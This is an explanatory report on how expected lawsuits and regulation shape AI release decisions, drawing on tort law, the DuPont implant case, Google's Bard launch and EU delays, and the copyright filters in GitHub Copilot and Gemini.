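# How expected legal liability shapes AI developers' release decisions

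## Expected lawsuits as an influence on decisions made before any harm

Legal liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to pay for harm one has caused. AI developers face it mostly through lawsuits, in which someone claims that a model, or a product built on one, injured them and asks a court to order compensation. A company that expects such a lawsuit may add a filter, rewrite a contract, print a warning or postpone a launch before anyone is harmed. Expected liability can therefore shape a release decision, meaning a developer's choice of whether, when, to whom and with what restrictions to make a model or product available.

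In the United States, expected lawsuits have considerable room to influence developers' decisions because little other law applies before release. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls the advance regulation of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents) "anemic", and expects tort law, the ordinary law of injuries, to largely govern them until that changes. The effect of expected lawsuits therefore depends heavily on which harms a company's lawyers can imagine a claim for. They can more easily imagine one over a false accusation against a named person, which resembles disputes that courts have handled for centuries, than one over help with starting an epidemic. So it is an open question how far expected liability leads developers to guard against catastrophic risk (mass deaths or losses of many billions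 of dollars), rather than mainly against harms that courts already know how to handle.

### Acting on a prediction

Control engineers distinguish feedback, which responds to a problem already observed, from feedforward, which responds to a predicted one. A thermostat uses feedback when it turns on the heating after a room has grown cold. A heating system uses feedforward if it starts when a sensor detects that the front door has opened, before the temperature drops. A company may redesign a product after losing a verdict, which is feedback, or because its lawyers expect to lose one, which is feedforward.

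Feedforward is attractive because it is much faster than waiting for courts to rule. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a final judgment can come several years or even decades after a claim is filed, and that the parties settle most viable claims before any judgment. A developer that relied on judgments to learn what to fix might wait through many generations of models.

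The weakness of feedforward is that it depends on an accurate prediction. If someone opens a window that has no sensor, the heater stays off and the room goes cold. In *Feedforward Control under the Presence of Uncertainty*, Faanes and Skogestad worked out how wrong a prediction can be before it does damage. For a controller that simply inverts its own model of the process, the share of the disturbance that gets through equals the relative error in the model. With an error of 20%, a fifth of the disturbance remains. With an error above 100%, the result is worse than with no control. Errors can reach 100% quite easily. If the correction acts a third more strongly than the model assumes, and the disturbance a third more weakly, the controller pushes back about twice as hard as it should, leaving an error as large as the original one in the opposite direction.

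A developer that tries to predict its liability before releasing a product can err in either direction. If it underestimates a risk, it takes no precaution, and nothing corrects the mistake until someone gets hurt. If it overestimates a risk, it withholds something useful and may never discover the mistake, because an unreleased product gives the company no evidence that its fear was excessive.

### The law behind the prediction

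Tort law lets people who are wrongfully injured sue for damages. In the United States it is mostly state law, made by judges case by case, and it covers new technologies by default, even before a statute addresses them.

Its most general rule is negligence, liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The best-known account of "reasonable" comes from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that drifted away and sank while the employee who should have been watching it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

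B < P × L

that is, when the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If keeping a watchman aboard costs $100 and an unattended barge has a 1% chance of doing $50,000 of damage, the expected harm is $500 and the owner should have paid for the watchman.

Courts seldom have such precise numbers. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, judges and juries rely instead on precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes, and industry standards and customs. Failure to follow an industry's safety practices counts as strong evidence of negligence, so once most developers have adopted a safeguard, omitting it becomes legally risky for the rest.

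Strict liability is liability for harm even where the defendant took reasonable care. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing the most capable AI systems could conceivably qualify, but add that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities. Product liability makes sellers liable for defective products, including those with defective designs or missing warnings. It combines strict rules with negligence-like ones, in a mix that varies by state. In 2024 it was unsettled whether software is a "product", though the most common answer seemed to be that it is not, unless it is part of a physical object. Ramakrishnan reports that state and federal courts have since begun to hear the first major batch of tort suits over foundation models.

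Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable company could have anticipated that kind of harm. Foreseeability matters most when a third party misuses a model. Courts now tend to excuse the maker only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which is harder for AI companies to argue when they have publicly warned about serious misuse. But courts can interpret foreseeability flexibly, and some have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, so a developer's liability may vary by state.

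Finally, courts can award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish and deter especially blameworthy conduct. These are hard to plan for because a jury's anger is harder to predict than medical costs.

### Putting a price on a claim

These rules enter a business decision as an estimate of cost. Expected liability is what a company expects a harm to cost it in law:

expected liability = (chance of the harm × chance that a court holds the company liable × damages) + cost of defence

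Suppose a developer thinks it has a 20% chance of losing a $100 million claim over something its model might produce. For $2 million, it can build an output filter, software that checks the model's output and blocks or changes some of it, which would cut that chance to 5%. Leaving aside defence costs, the filter would reduce expected damages by $15 million, from $20 million to $5 million, so the company should build it. The filter would break even if the claim were worth only about $13 million. The possibility of a lawsuit would then have changed the product before anyone sued, even if no one ever does.

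The 20% in this example is the product of two chances. Suppose the harm has a 40% chance of occurring, and a court would hold the company liable in half of such cases. A working filter that cuts the chance of harm to 10% reduces the combined chance to 5% (10% × 50%). The company could reach the same 5% by rewriting its terms of service, if that lowered the chance of liability from 50% to 12.5% (40% × 12.5%). Either change saves the same $15 million. The new terms probably cost less than the filter, but they leave the harm as likely as before.

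Hand's P × L covers the expected harm to everyone the barge might strike, whereas a company's expected liability covers only the part of the harm it would have to pay for through the courts. A victim may never learn which system was involved or may not find a lawyer, and no court can collect more than the company owns. A company can also face costs when it was not at fault, since it still has to pay for its defence.

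*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examines whether the outputs developers look for in "red teaming", the deliberate probing of a model for harmful behaviour, create enough legal risk to make safety spending worthwhile. These outputs range from invented accusations against real people to instructions for building a nuclear weapon. The paper considers defamation, speech integral to criminal conduct and wrongful death, and finds many obstacles to liability. It predates most of the litigation over these models, so it is better evidence of what a careful lawyer could have predicted in 2023 than of what a court would decide now. Still, it shows that a behaviour can look alarming in testing and carry little legal risk.

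### Suppliers who stopped selling: medical implants

The clearest measured case of companies retreating from expected lawsuits comes from outside AI, in medical implants. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the jaw joint. Surgeons liked its device at first, but then began to find that it fragmented inside patients. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the process took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of its polymer, and its total revenue from them was a few thousand dollars.

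Other suppliers were watching, and similar litigation over silicone breast implants was already under way. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey at the time, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of product liability suits as their main reason. They said openly that they did not want to end up in DuPont's position. Many of those that kept selling demanded an indemnity (a promise by the buyer to cover the supplier's legal costs and damages) and proof that the buyer could afford to honour it.

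DuPont announced its withdrawal in a letter to customers dated 15 January 1993, which Galasso and Luo reprint in an appendix. The company cited the "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with implant makers and said it would end sales for permanent implants by 31 January 1994. Customers making temporary implants could still buy, but only directly from DuPont and under contracts with risk-management terms.

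The economists Galasso and Luo studied how this retreat affected the development of new implants. They took 46,645 American medical device patents with application dates between 1985 and 1995, sorted into 2,696 narrow technology classes, and used a text-matching program to find the classes that consisted mostly of implants. They then compared the change in patenting in those classes after 1990 with the change in other medical devices. To keep the defective products out of the result, they dropped the classes covering jaw and breast implants, which left devices such as heart valves and artificial hips that had no part in the scandals.

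Patenting in the implant classes fell by 36% relative to other devices, or about 0.56 fewer patents per class per year than the 1.54 expected. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened through 1995 as more suppliers left. The decline might also have come from patients losing faith in implants or from implant makers fearing suits against themselves. Galasso and Luo therefore compared American firms with foreign ones, which sold into the same market under the same product liability law but had easier access to non-American materials. Implant patenting by the American firms fell relative to that of the foreign firms. Applications to the Food and Drug Administration for the highest-risk class of devices fell too. DuPont's own polymer patenting did not decline.

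A simple model in the same study explains why suppliers left instead of raising their prices. In the model, implant makers value a unit of material, after their own development costs, at anything from 0 to 1, and the supplier expects a legal loss of *l* on each unit sold. At price *p* the supplier earns *p* − *l* per unit and sells 1 − *p* units, so its best price is (1 + *l*)/2. As *l* rises, the price rises and fewer makers buy. Once *l* passes 1, the expected loss on a unit exceeds what any maker would pay for it, so the supplier does best to leave the market and sell only to its other customers. Galasso and Luo define *l* to include defence costs, the time of the supplier's own staff and its dislike of unpredictable outcomes.

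On that account DuPont calculated correctly, because a few thousand dollars of revenue could never justify $40 million of legal costs, even for a company certain of winning. The implicit prediction that legal exposure would match a product's danger was wrong. Suppliers treated a pacemaker much as they treated a failed jaw implant, and the number of patents fell among the most valuable as well as the marginal ones. Galasso and Luo put the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, with a central estimate of $11.9 billion for four types of implant. They call these figures illustrative, and the calculation does not fully count the injuries that patients may have escaped because fewer new devices reached them. The study therefore shows that caution spread well beyond the products that had failed, but it does not settle whether patients were worse off on balance.

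This effect should not be taken as typical of liability. Two earlier studies, one of them by the same pair, found that greater expected liability went with more research and patenting, presumably because liability also rewards safer designs. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that lawsuits against device makers themselves had only a narrow effect on new products. Across 45 leading firms between 1995 and 2020, defendants became about 40% less likely to submit new products in the categories under litigation while the cases lasted, typically seven years, but submissions then recovered. Neighbouring categories showed no decline, and devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones.

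The difference probably lies in how much each company stood to lose by leaving the market. A device maker depends on its devices for revenue and has reason to fix them, while implants were a negligible part of DuPont's business. Galasso and Luo name artificial intelligence as a field where suppliers could face the same problem, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the businesses building on the technology are small enough to go bankrupt. A developer that sells access to one general-purpose model for thousands of uses somewhat resembles a polymer supplier. If the parallel holds, it would likely give up uses that bring in little revenue but high legal exposure, and defend its main product by other means.

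In the implant case, Congress eventually corrected the problem by passing a law in 1998 that exempted suppliers of raw materials from liability, as long as the materials were not defective and the supplier took no part in designing, testing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later.

### Reading a company's motives

The evidence about AI developers is patchier than the unusually good evidence the implant suppliers left. Judging whether expected liability changed a given decision requires answering four questions.

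1. What exposure did the company expect? A general fear of lawyers explains little. The useful evidence identifies a kind of claim, a likely claimant and some idea of the sum at stake.
2. What shows that this expectation moved the decision? A statement by the company or an internal document is best. Timing helps as well: a measure that came before the first claim cannot have been a reaction to that claim, although it may have had nothing to do with law.
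3. Did the release itself change? A company may delay a product, alter it or restrict who can use it. It may also ship the same product on the same day with new legal wording.
4. Did the harm fall, or only the exposure? The filter and the rewritten terms of service in the example above save the company the same amount of money.

DuPont expected suits from implant patients, said in writing that costs drove its decision, and stopped selling. Whether patients suffered less harm as a result is unknown. DuPont withdrew after hundreds of people had sued it, so it was responding to actual lawsuits. For a supplier that had never faced an implant suit and left after watching DuPont, the same lawsuits were a sign of what to expect. Much of what AI developers do may likewise be partly a response to past lawsuits and partly an attempt to avoid future ones, since a claim against one company can warn the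 rest.

The question about motive is usually the hardest to answer. A safeguard that lowers legal exposure may also protect users, please regulators and prevent bad press, and the people who approved it may not themselves know which reason was decisive. Legal advice normally stays confidential, and companies have reason to avoid leaving a record. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, a serious drawback when the public depends on them to find those risks. Galasso and Luo note that a plaintiff's lawyers may use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective, and that legal professionals advise care before changing a product during a lawsuit. A developer that makes a change because it fears a claim therefore has good reason to describe the change as a routine improvement, or not to describe it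 at all. DuPont, by contrast, had to give its customers a reason for cutting them off, and its letter entered the public record through a Senate hearing the following year.

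## Google's chatbot: review before launch

Google had a working chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but chose not to offer it to the public. It released one in March 2023, although some of its reviewers had judged it unready. Leaked slides, employees' accounts and court testimony have made this one of the better-documented release decisions in AI. They show considerable caution, but Google's executives mostly attributed it to concern for the company's reputation. The influence of law is easier to see in products that American companies launched in the United States but held back from the European Union.

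### From LaMDA to Bard

Two Google researchers had built a chatbot by early 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. Executives feared that releasing it would hurt Google's reputation and its $200 billion search advertising business. They also worried about news publishers, who were already feuding with Google and would lose visitors if a chatbot condensed their pages into a paragraph.

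The technology became known as LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). In August 2022 Google let some users try it in the AI Test Kitchen app, which limited conversations to structured scenarios. That November, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company did not want people to "produce stuff en masse without any controls" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

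At a staff meeting in December, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk". They reasoned, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, that a chatbot's mistakes could make people trust Google's other products less, while a start-up had little to lose. Dean also mentioned bias, toxicity and safety. In the press accounts, neither man mentioned lawsuits.

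By then Google was already changing course. The New York Times reported, in an article that the Khaleej Times reprinted, that Pichai had declared a "code red". Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, a review council that included Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, met to go over the company's AI plans. A slide presentation described more than 20 products for 2023, a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", and an intention to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept.

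The same slides contain the best evidence that Google was also thinking about the law before it released the product. They listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's primary risks. To address the first two, they proposed filtering copyrighted material out of answers and stopping the AI from sharing personal information. The slides do not show how large Google thought its legal exposure was, or whether it would have built the filters without that exposure.

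Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft planned to show a version of its Bing search engine that used ChatGPT. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, quotes one employee who tested Bard and called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third found that its scuba-diving answers would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking the company not to launch Bard.

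In March, members of the team responsible for Google's AI principles submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled it, according to Bloomberg's sources. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with "enhanced guardrails, and appropriate disclaimers". She disputed who made the decision, but not that Google launched Bard despite the reviewers' objections. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

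Bloomberg relied on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, some of them plainly unhappy with the company. Others at Google thought Bard had been tested enough and was safer than its competitors. The employees also said leaders expected the public to forgive the shortcomings of anything labelled an "experiment", which is a judgement about reputation. The label might also help in court, since it tells users not to rely on the product, but nobody in these accounts gives that as the reason for using it.

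Bad diving advice could injure someone, who might then sue for negligence, but Google's slides did not list personal injury among the primary risks. Google had long experience of disputes over copyright, privacy and antitrust, whereas no court had yet dealt with a chatbot that gave a diver fatal advice. The list looks like the work of a company that predicts future lawsuits from past ones. However, one slide presentation is limited evidence, and Google's lawyers may well have discussed injuries in confidential advice.

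### How a launch review works

Expected lawsuits usually affect a product through its launch review, the set of approvals a team needs before release. According to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), a Google engineer's first-hand account of the company's practices, any change that users can see needs approval from several people outside the team that built it. They check legal, privacy, security, reliability and business requirements, among other things. An internal tool tracks the approvals, and each product area can set its own list of required approvals.

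Companies do not publish the whole procedure, and it differs between them. Put together, the descriptions from Google, Meta and Microsoft suggest roughly this sequence:

1. The product team describes what it wants to release. At Meta, under a system introduced in 2025, it fills in a questionnaire.
2. The company decides how much scrutiny the release needs. Google told the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that it uses a "risk map" to work out which risks matter for a given launch. Microsoft's submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes separate categories for "restricted", "sensitive" and "unsupported" uses.
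3. Specialists examine the product and its test results. Lawyers look at legal exposure while other staff check security, reliability and safety.
4. Reviewers approve the release, reject it or set conditions, such as a filter, a notice, an age limit or the exclusion of a country. The team then has to meet them.
5. Senior staff settle what remains. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, a Responsibility and Safety Council reviews a model's evaluations and makes the release decision, according to *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on an image generator. Separate reviews cover each application that uses the model.

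The lawyers' checklists are mostly confidential, but the law makes their main questions fairly predictable. On privacy, they ask where the training data came from, whether the company had a legal basis for using personal information, and whether the model might reveal it. On copyright, they ask how the company obtained its training material and whether the model can reproduce it. Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive practices, so they look for hidden charges, misleading design and features that are unsuitable for children. They also compare the marketing with the evidence. A company that advertises a chatbot as a reliable source of medical advice has made a promise that a customer or regulator can hold it to. The easiest fix is often to reword the advertisement, which doesn't change the chatbot itself.

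Whether reviewers can stop a launch depends on the company and the kind of review. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products in 2023 were almost entirely voluntary, except for cloud services and sensitive areas such as biometrics or children's products. Google scored products on their readiness, and engineers had to reach 100% on child safety. Gennai suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Legal approval was compulsory, at least under the 2017 procedure, but The Information reported that lawyers working at what managers called "Bard speed" could start and finish their review of a new feature in a day.

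Meta's reviewers had stronger powers because of a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which followed a legal dispute over the company's handling of personal information. Current and former employees said the agreement required Meta to conduct privacy reviews (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*). Product teams could not send an update to billions of users until risk assessors approved it.

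In 2025 Meta moved to automate up to 90% of these assessments, according to internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained. A team that completed the questionnaire would usually get an instant decision listing the risks and requirements, and would itself confirm that it had met the requirements. Human review became available on request. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, but the documents show that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the reporting contained "unfortunate mischaracterizations". Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, warned that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises". Decisions about European users stayed with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

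Companies want faster reviews partly because they have so many to do. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. Review is clearly routine at Microsoft, but these totals don't measure how often a reviewer changed a launch, which would be more useful here.

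### Released in America, held back in Europe

The effects of legal and reputational concerns on a release decision are hard to separate in a single launch, but comparing countries helps. If a company releases a product in the United States but withholds it from the European Union, fear of embarrassment is a poor explanation, because an embarrassing answer in the United States would quickly make news in Europe too. Differences in law, language or business plans are more likely explanations.

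When Google expanded its chatbot Bard "worldwide" in May 2023, it left out the EU, Neowin noted. In June, Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main EU privacy regulator, that it wanted to launch Bard in the EU that week. The commission had not seen a data protection impact assessment, a company's analysis of how its use of personal data could harm people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one for high-risk uses. Deputy commissioner Graham Doyle said that the regulator had urgently asked for the information and that "Bard will not now launch this week", according to Gizmodo.

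Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July. Akin's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) lists what had changed: users could find out how Google used their data, opt out of some uses, and choose whether it kept their conversations. Google also promised the regulator a report after three months. A legal requirement had delayed the release and changed the product. The changes gave people more control over their data but did not address the risk of bad diving advice. Google also remained legally exposed, and the Data Protection Commission (2024) later opened an inquiry into whether Google had been required to carry out an impact assessment for PaLM 2, the model underlying Bard.

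The United Kingdom had kept a nearly identical data protection law after leaving the EU, but Bard had been available there since March. The British regulator did not ask Google for its impact assessments until 15 June, in a letter that the ICO (2023) published. The laws were therefore too similar to explain the different launch dates, but the regulators had asked at different times.

In July 2024, Meta likewise said it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". These models handle images, audio and video as well as text. Axios' *Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* (2024) traces the dispute to the GDPR. Regulators had told Meta in June to pause training on Europeans' public posts, then sent it dozens of questions. Meta still planned to release the multimodal model in Britain, where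 it said it saw less uncertainty, and a larger text-only model in the EU.

Apple's case in 2026 concerned competition law. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. In June Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would be available in the EU on Macs but not on iPhones and iPads. This split closely matches the law's reach, since the European Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the act but not the Mac's. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that the Commission's reading would give any rival assistant access to private data without adequate protection. According to Newsday (2026), a Commission spokesman replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", that nothing in the act prevented the launch, and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month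 exemption. By its own account Apple was protecting its users' data, but it was also resisting a duty to help its competitors.

These cases are exceptions. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all data protection, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support.

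Delays became rarer over time. GovAI found none among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026, though companies restricted a few other models worldwide because of dangerous capabilities. It also found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delays. The act requires makers of the most capable models to assess large-scale risks, but these duties began only in August 2025, and regulators could not enforce them during the period studied. The delays so far have therefore come mostly from privacy law, which has established regulators and a history of fines.

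GovAI judged companies' motives from public sources, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators. According to the think tank CEPA, many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying launches to make a political point. That suspicion is more plausible for Meta and Apple, which announced their decisions as public complaints, than for Google, which changed Bard and launched it within a month.

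Regulators can also impose fines without waiting for a victim to sue for damages. *Safety Compliance* (2025) reports that fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover under the GDPR, and €35 million or 7% under the AI Act. Because the maximum depends on the company's size, a small injury can lead to an enormous fine. Suppose a company with a turnover of $100 billion would gain $50 million by launching now instead of in three months. If it has a 2% chance of receiving the maximum GDPR fine of $4 billion, the expected cost is $80 million, so it waits. In a country with the same law but a less active regulator, the chance might be 1% and the expected cost $40 million, so it launches. This could explain the difference between the EU and Britain, although the companies' real estimates are unknown.

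Europeans can also claim compensation under the GDPR, but Google and Meta were dealing with regulators who were already asking questions. The European delays are good evidence that expected legal costs can postpone a release, but weaker evidence that a company will respond the same way to a future claimant whom nobody has yet identified.

### How far competition overrode caution

Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified at the company's antitrust trial in October 2023 that Google had been keeping its chatbot technology "behind the covers" while gradually developing it. According to Fortune (2023), the Justice Department argued that this hesitation ended once Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing became public. Bloomberg's sources place Google's "code red" in December 2022, before that news, which suggests that ChatGPT's popularity alone was enough to end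 the hesitation.

ChatGPT's success hardly changed what an injured user could claim from Google. If anything, it slightly lowered the legal risk, since courts judge reasonable care partly by what the rest of an industry does. Its larger effect was to make waiting riskier for Google. It probably also made mistakes less embarrassing, because millions of people had seen a chatbot invent things and kept using it. Google's reversal within four months is therefore easier to explain if the main obstacle to launching had been reputation rather than liability.

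Competition seems to have overridden Google's caution about timing and general accuracy. Most of the precautions Google kept, such as disclaimers and limited access, caused little delay, though the child-safety threshold may have been an exception. But Google still held Bard back from the EU from March until July 2023, when the race with OpenAI and Microsoft was most intense. The Irish commission could delay the launch by asking for a document, whereas Google's senior leaders were free to launch Bard despite a written warning from the company's own reviewers that it could cause harm.

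## Filters that stop a model from repeating copyrighted work

In slides planning its response to ChatGPT, Google proposed filtering copyrighted material out of a chatbot's answers. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, had already released a filter of this kind in June 2022 for Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types and occasionally suggests a passage that someone else wrote. The filter came out about five months before the first lawsuit over such copying, so it is a good test of whether a company will act before anyone sues.

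### How Copilot's filter works

Most open-source licences let people copy code only if they include the author's name, a copyright notice and the text of the licence. A programmer who accepts a Copilot suggestion copied from open-source code may not know that these conditions apply.

The filter compares each suggestion, together with the code around it, with an index of all public code on GitHub. A match of about 150 characters, or a few lines of code, triggers it, not counting spaces and line breaks. Because the surrounding code counts toward the match, even a short suggestion can trigger the filter if it completes a passage the user has already begun.

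Users can choose whether Copilot blocks or allows matches, and GitHub lets employers control this setting for their staff. When set to block matches, Copilot discards the suggestion before the user sees it. When set to allow them, it shows the code. Since a trial that GitHub (2023) announced in August 2023, it can also list the repositories where the code appears and their licences.

GitHub's documentation says that less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code, and it describes several gaps. GitHub refreshes its index only every few months and leaves out private repositories and code published elsewhere. Copilot does not look up references for suggestions that the user has altered, and some Copilot products cannot block matches.

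### Whether GitHub anticipated the lawsuit

GitHub knew from the start that Copilot sometimes copied its training data. In June 2021, the month it opened Copilot to a limited group of users, GitHub (2021) published a count from a trial among nearly 300 employees. An automated search of 453,780 suggestions in the programming language Python found 473 that shared at least 60 consecutive words and symbols with the training data. A GitHub engineer then removed repeats, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, and routine ways of doing common tasks. That left 41 "recitations", or about one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot. In the same post, GitHub promised a tool that would tell users when Copilot was quoting.

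GitHub also had reason to expect a claim, and knew roughly who might sue and over what. In June 2021 Nat Friedman, then its chief executive, asserted that training on public data was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's permission. According to the *Second Amended Complaint* (2024), which programmers later filed against GitHub, the Software Freedom Conservancy, an open-source advocacy group, asked that month for the legal basis of this position and never got one.

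There is no evidence that this knowledge led to the filter. The 2021 post gave a different reason for detecting matches, which was to let users credit the original author or decide not to use the code. GitHub released the filter in the month it began charging for Copilot, so it may have wanted to reassure paying customers. Legal risk could still have mattered, since those customers would be publishing any copied code. The filter preceded the lawsuit but followed a year of public objections.

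GitHub's next step is weaker evidence of foresight, because criticism of Copilot had become specific by then. On 1 November 2022, two days before the lawsuit, GitHub announced in *Preview* (2022) that Copilot would begin in 2023 to identify the sources of matching code. OnMSFT reported that on 16 October Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, had posted that Copilot produced "large chunks of my copyrighted code" even with the block on public code switched on.

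### The filter in court

In *Doe v. GitHub*, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had supplied Copilot's model. One claim was under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing information such as the author's name from a copyrighted work. Their complaint gave what they called an extreme underestimate of the violations. If 1% of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received licensed code just once, there would have been 12,000 incidents. They counted three violations per incident, for the missing author's name, copyright notice and licence, which made 36,000 in total. The act sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so even this estimate implied at least $90 million. A company that gave the claim a 5% chance of success would have expected to lose at least $4.5 million. That could easily justify a filter, especially as GitHub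 had already written similar search software for its 2021 study.

The programmers also argued that GitHub's filter, a tool for detecting copies, proved that Copilot could make them. Judge Jon Tigar rejected this argument in an order that Saveri, Butterick and colleagues (2024) reproduce in *Petition for Permission to Appeal Order Certified Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)*. He found that the programmers had not explained how the tool made it plausible that Copilot would produce exact copies in normal use. He dismissed the section 1202(b) claim because they had not shown a single identical copy, but let their claim for breach of the open-source licences continue. The tactic that Galasso and Luo had warned about failed here, though this is only one judge's view of one product.

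The programmers lost again on appeal in September 2026. Judge Eric Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, wrote for the Ninth Circuit that Copilot created new works that had never contained the author's name or licence, rather than removing anything from an existing copy. The court declined to consider a separate theory about the training process because the programmers had forfeited it.

If GitHub built the filter because of section 1202(b), it was guarding against a claim that later failed. GitHub could hardly have known that in 2022, because courts disagreed for years about whether the section required an identical copy. The appeal did not cover the licence claims, which Tigar had allowed to proceed.

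### Why models repeat text, and what matching misses

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Usually many continuations are plausible, and the text it generates is new. But if a passage appeared in the training data hundreds of times, its original wording can be much more probable than any alternative, and the model reproduces it.

GitHub's 2021 count fits this explanation. All 41 recitations came from code that appeared in at least ten public files, and 35 of them came from code in more than a hundred. Copilot also recited code most often near the beginning of a file, when it had little context. GitHub later made Copilot wait until a file contained a minimum amount of text before suggesting code, which prevents some recitations without checking the output.

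The programmers' complaint quotes *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, by Carlini and colleagues, who found that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of times a passage is repeated in the training data and the length of the prompt. Models are therefore especially likely to memorise popular songs and novels, which people copy all over the internet. The copyright owners of these works also tend to be companies that can afford to sue.

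A filter that looks for exact matches catches only the most literal copying. Ignoring line breaks helps it catch reformatted code, but renaming a few variables can break up a matching run of characters without changing what the program does. The programmers alleged that Copilot produced modified copies more often than identical ones. Similarly, a close paraphrase of a chapter may share no long run of words with the original.

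Copyright protects a particular expression and generally not a style, so a novelist usually has no claim against a model that imitates their style without copying any passages. A close paraphrase can still infringe, and so can a new picture of a famous cartoon character. But exact copying is the easiest to prove, because a plaintiff can print the two texts side by side, so a company worried about lawsuits has good reason to filter out exact copies first.

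### Recitation, lyrics and cartoon characters

Google built a similar check into the interface that other companies' software uses to access its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *FinishReason* lists the reasons a model may stop writing, and one of them, "RECITATION", means that Google's system flagged the response for "unauthorized citations". The definition does not give the length of match that triggers the block. Developers apparently cannot turn the check off. In the forum thread *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, someone told a developer that there was no way to bypass it and suggested making the output more varied or trying again.

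It is unclear whether Google introduced this block before or after the first copyright claims over its models, although it had proposed such a filter before releasing Bard.

Eight music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over its use of song lyrics to train its Claude models and Claude's reproduction of those lyrics. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* (2024), the two sides reached a partial agreement on 30 December 2024 that required Anthropic to maintain its guardrails against infringing output and apply them to future models. Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement within days, as PPC Land reported.

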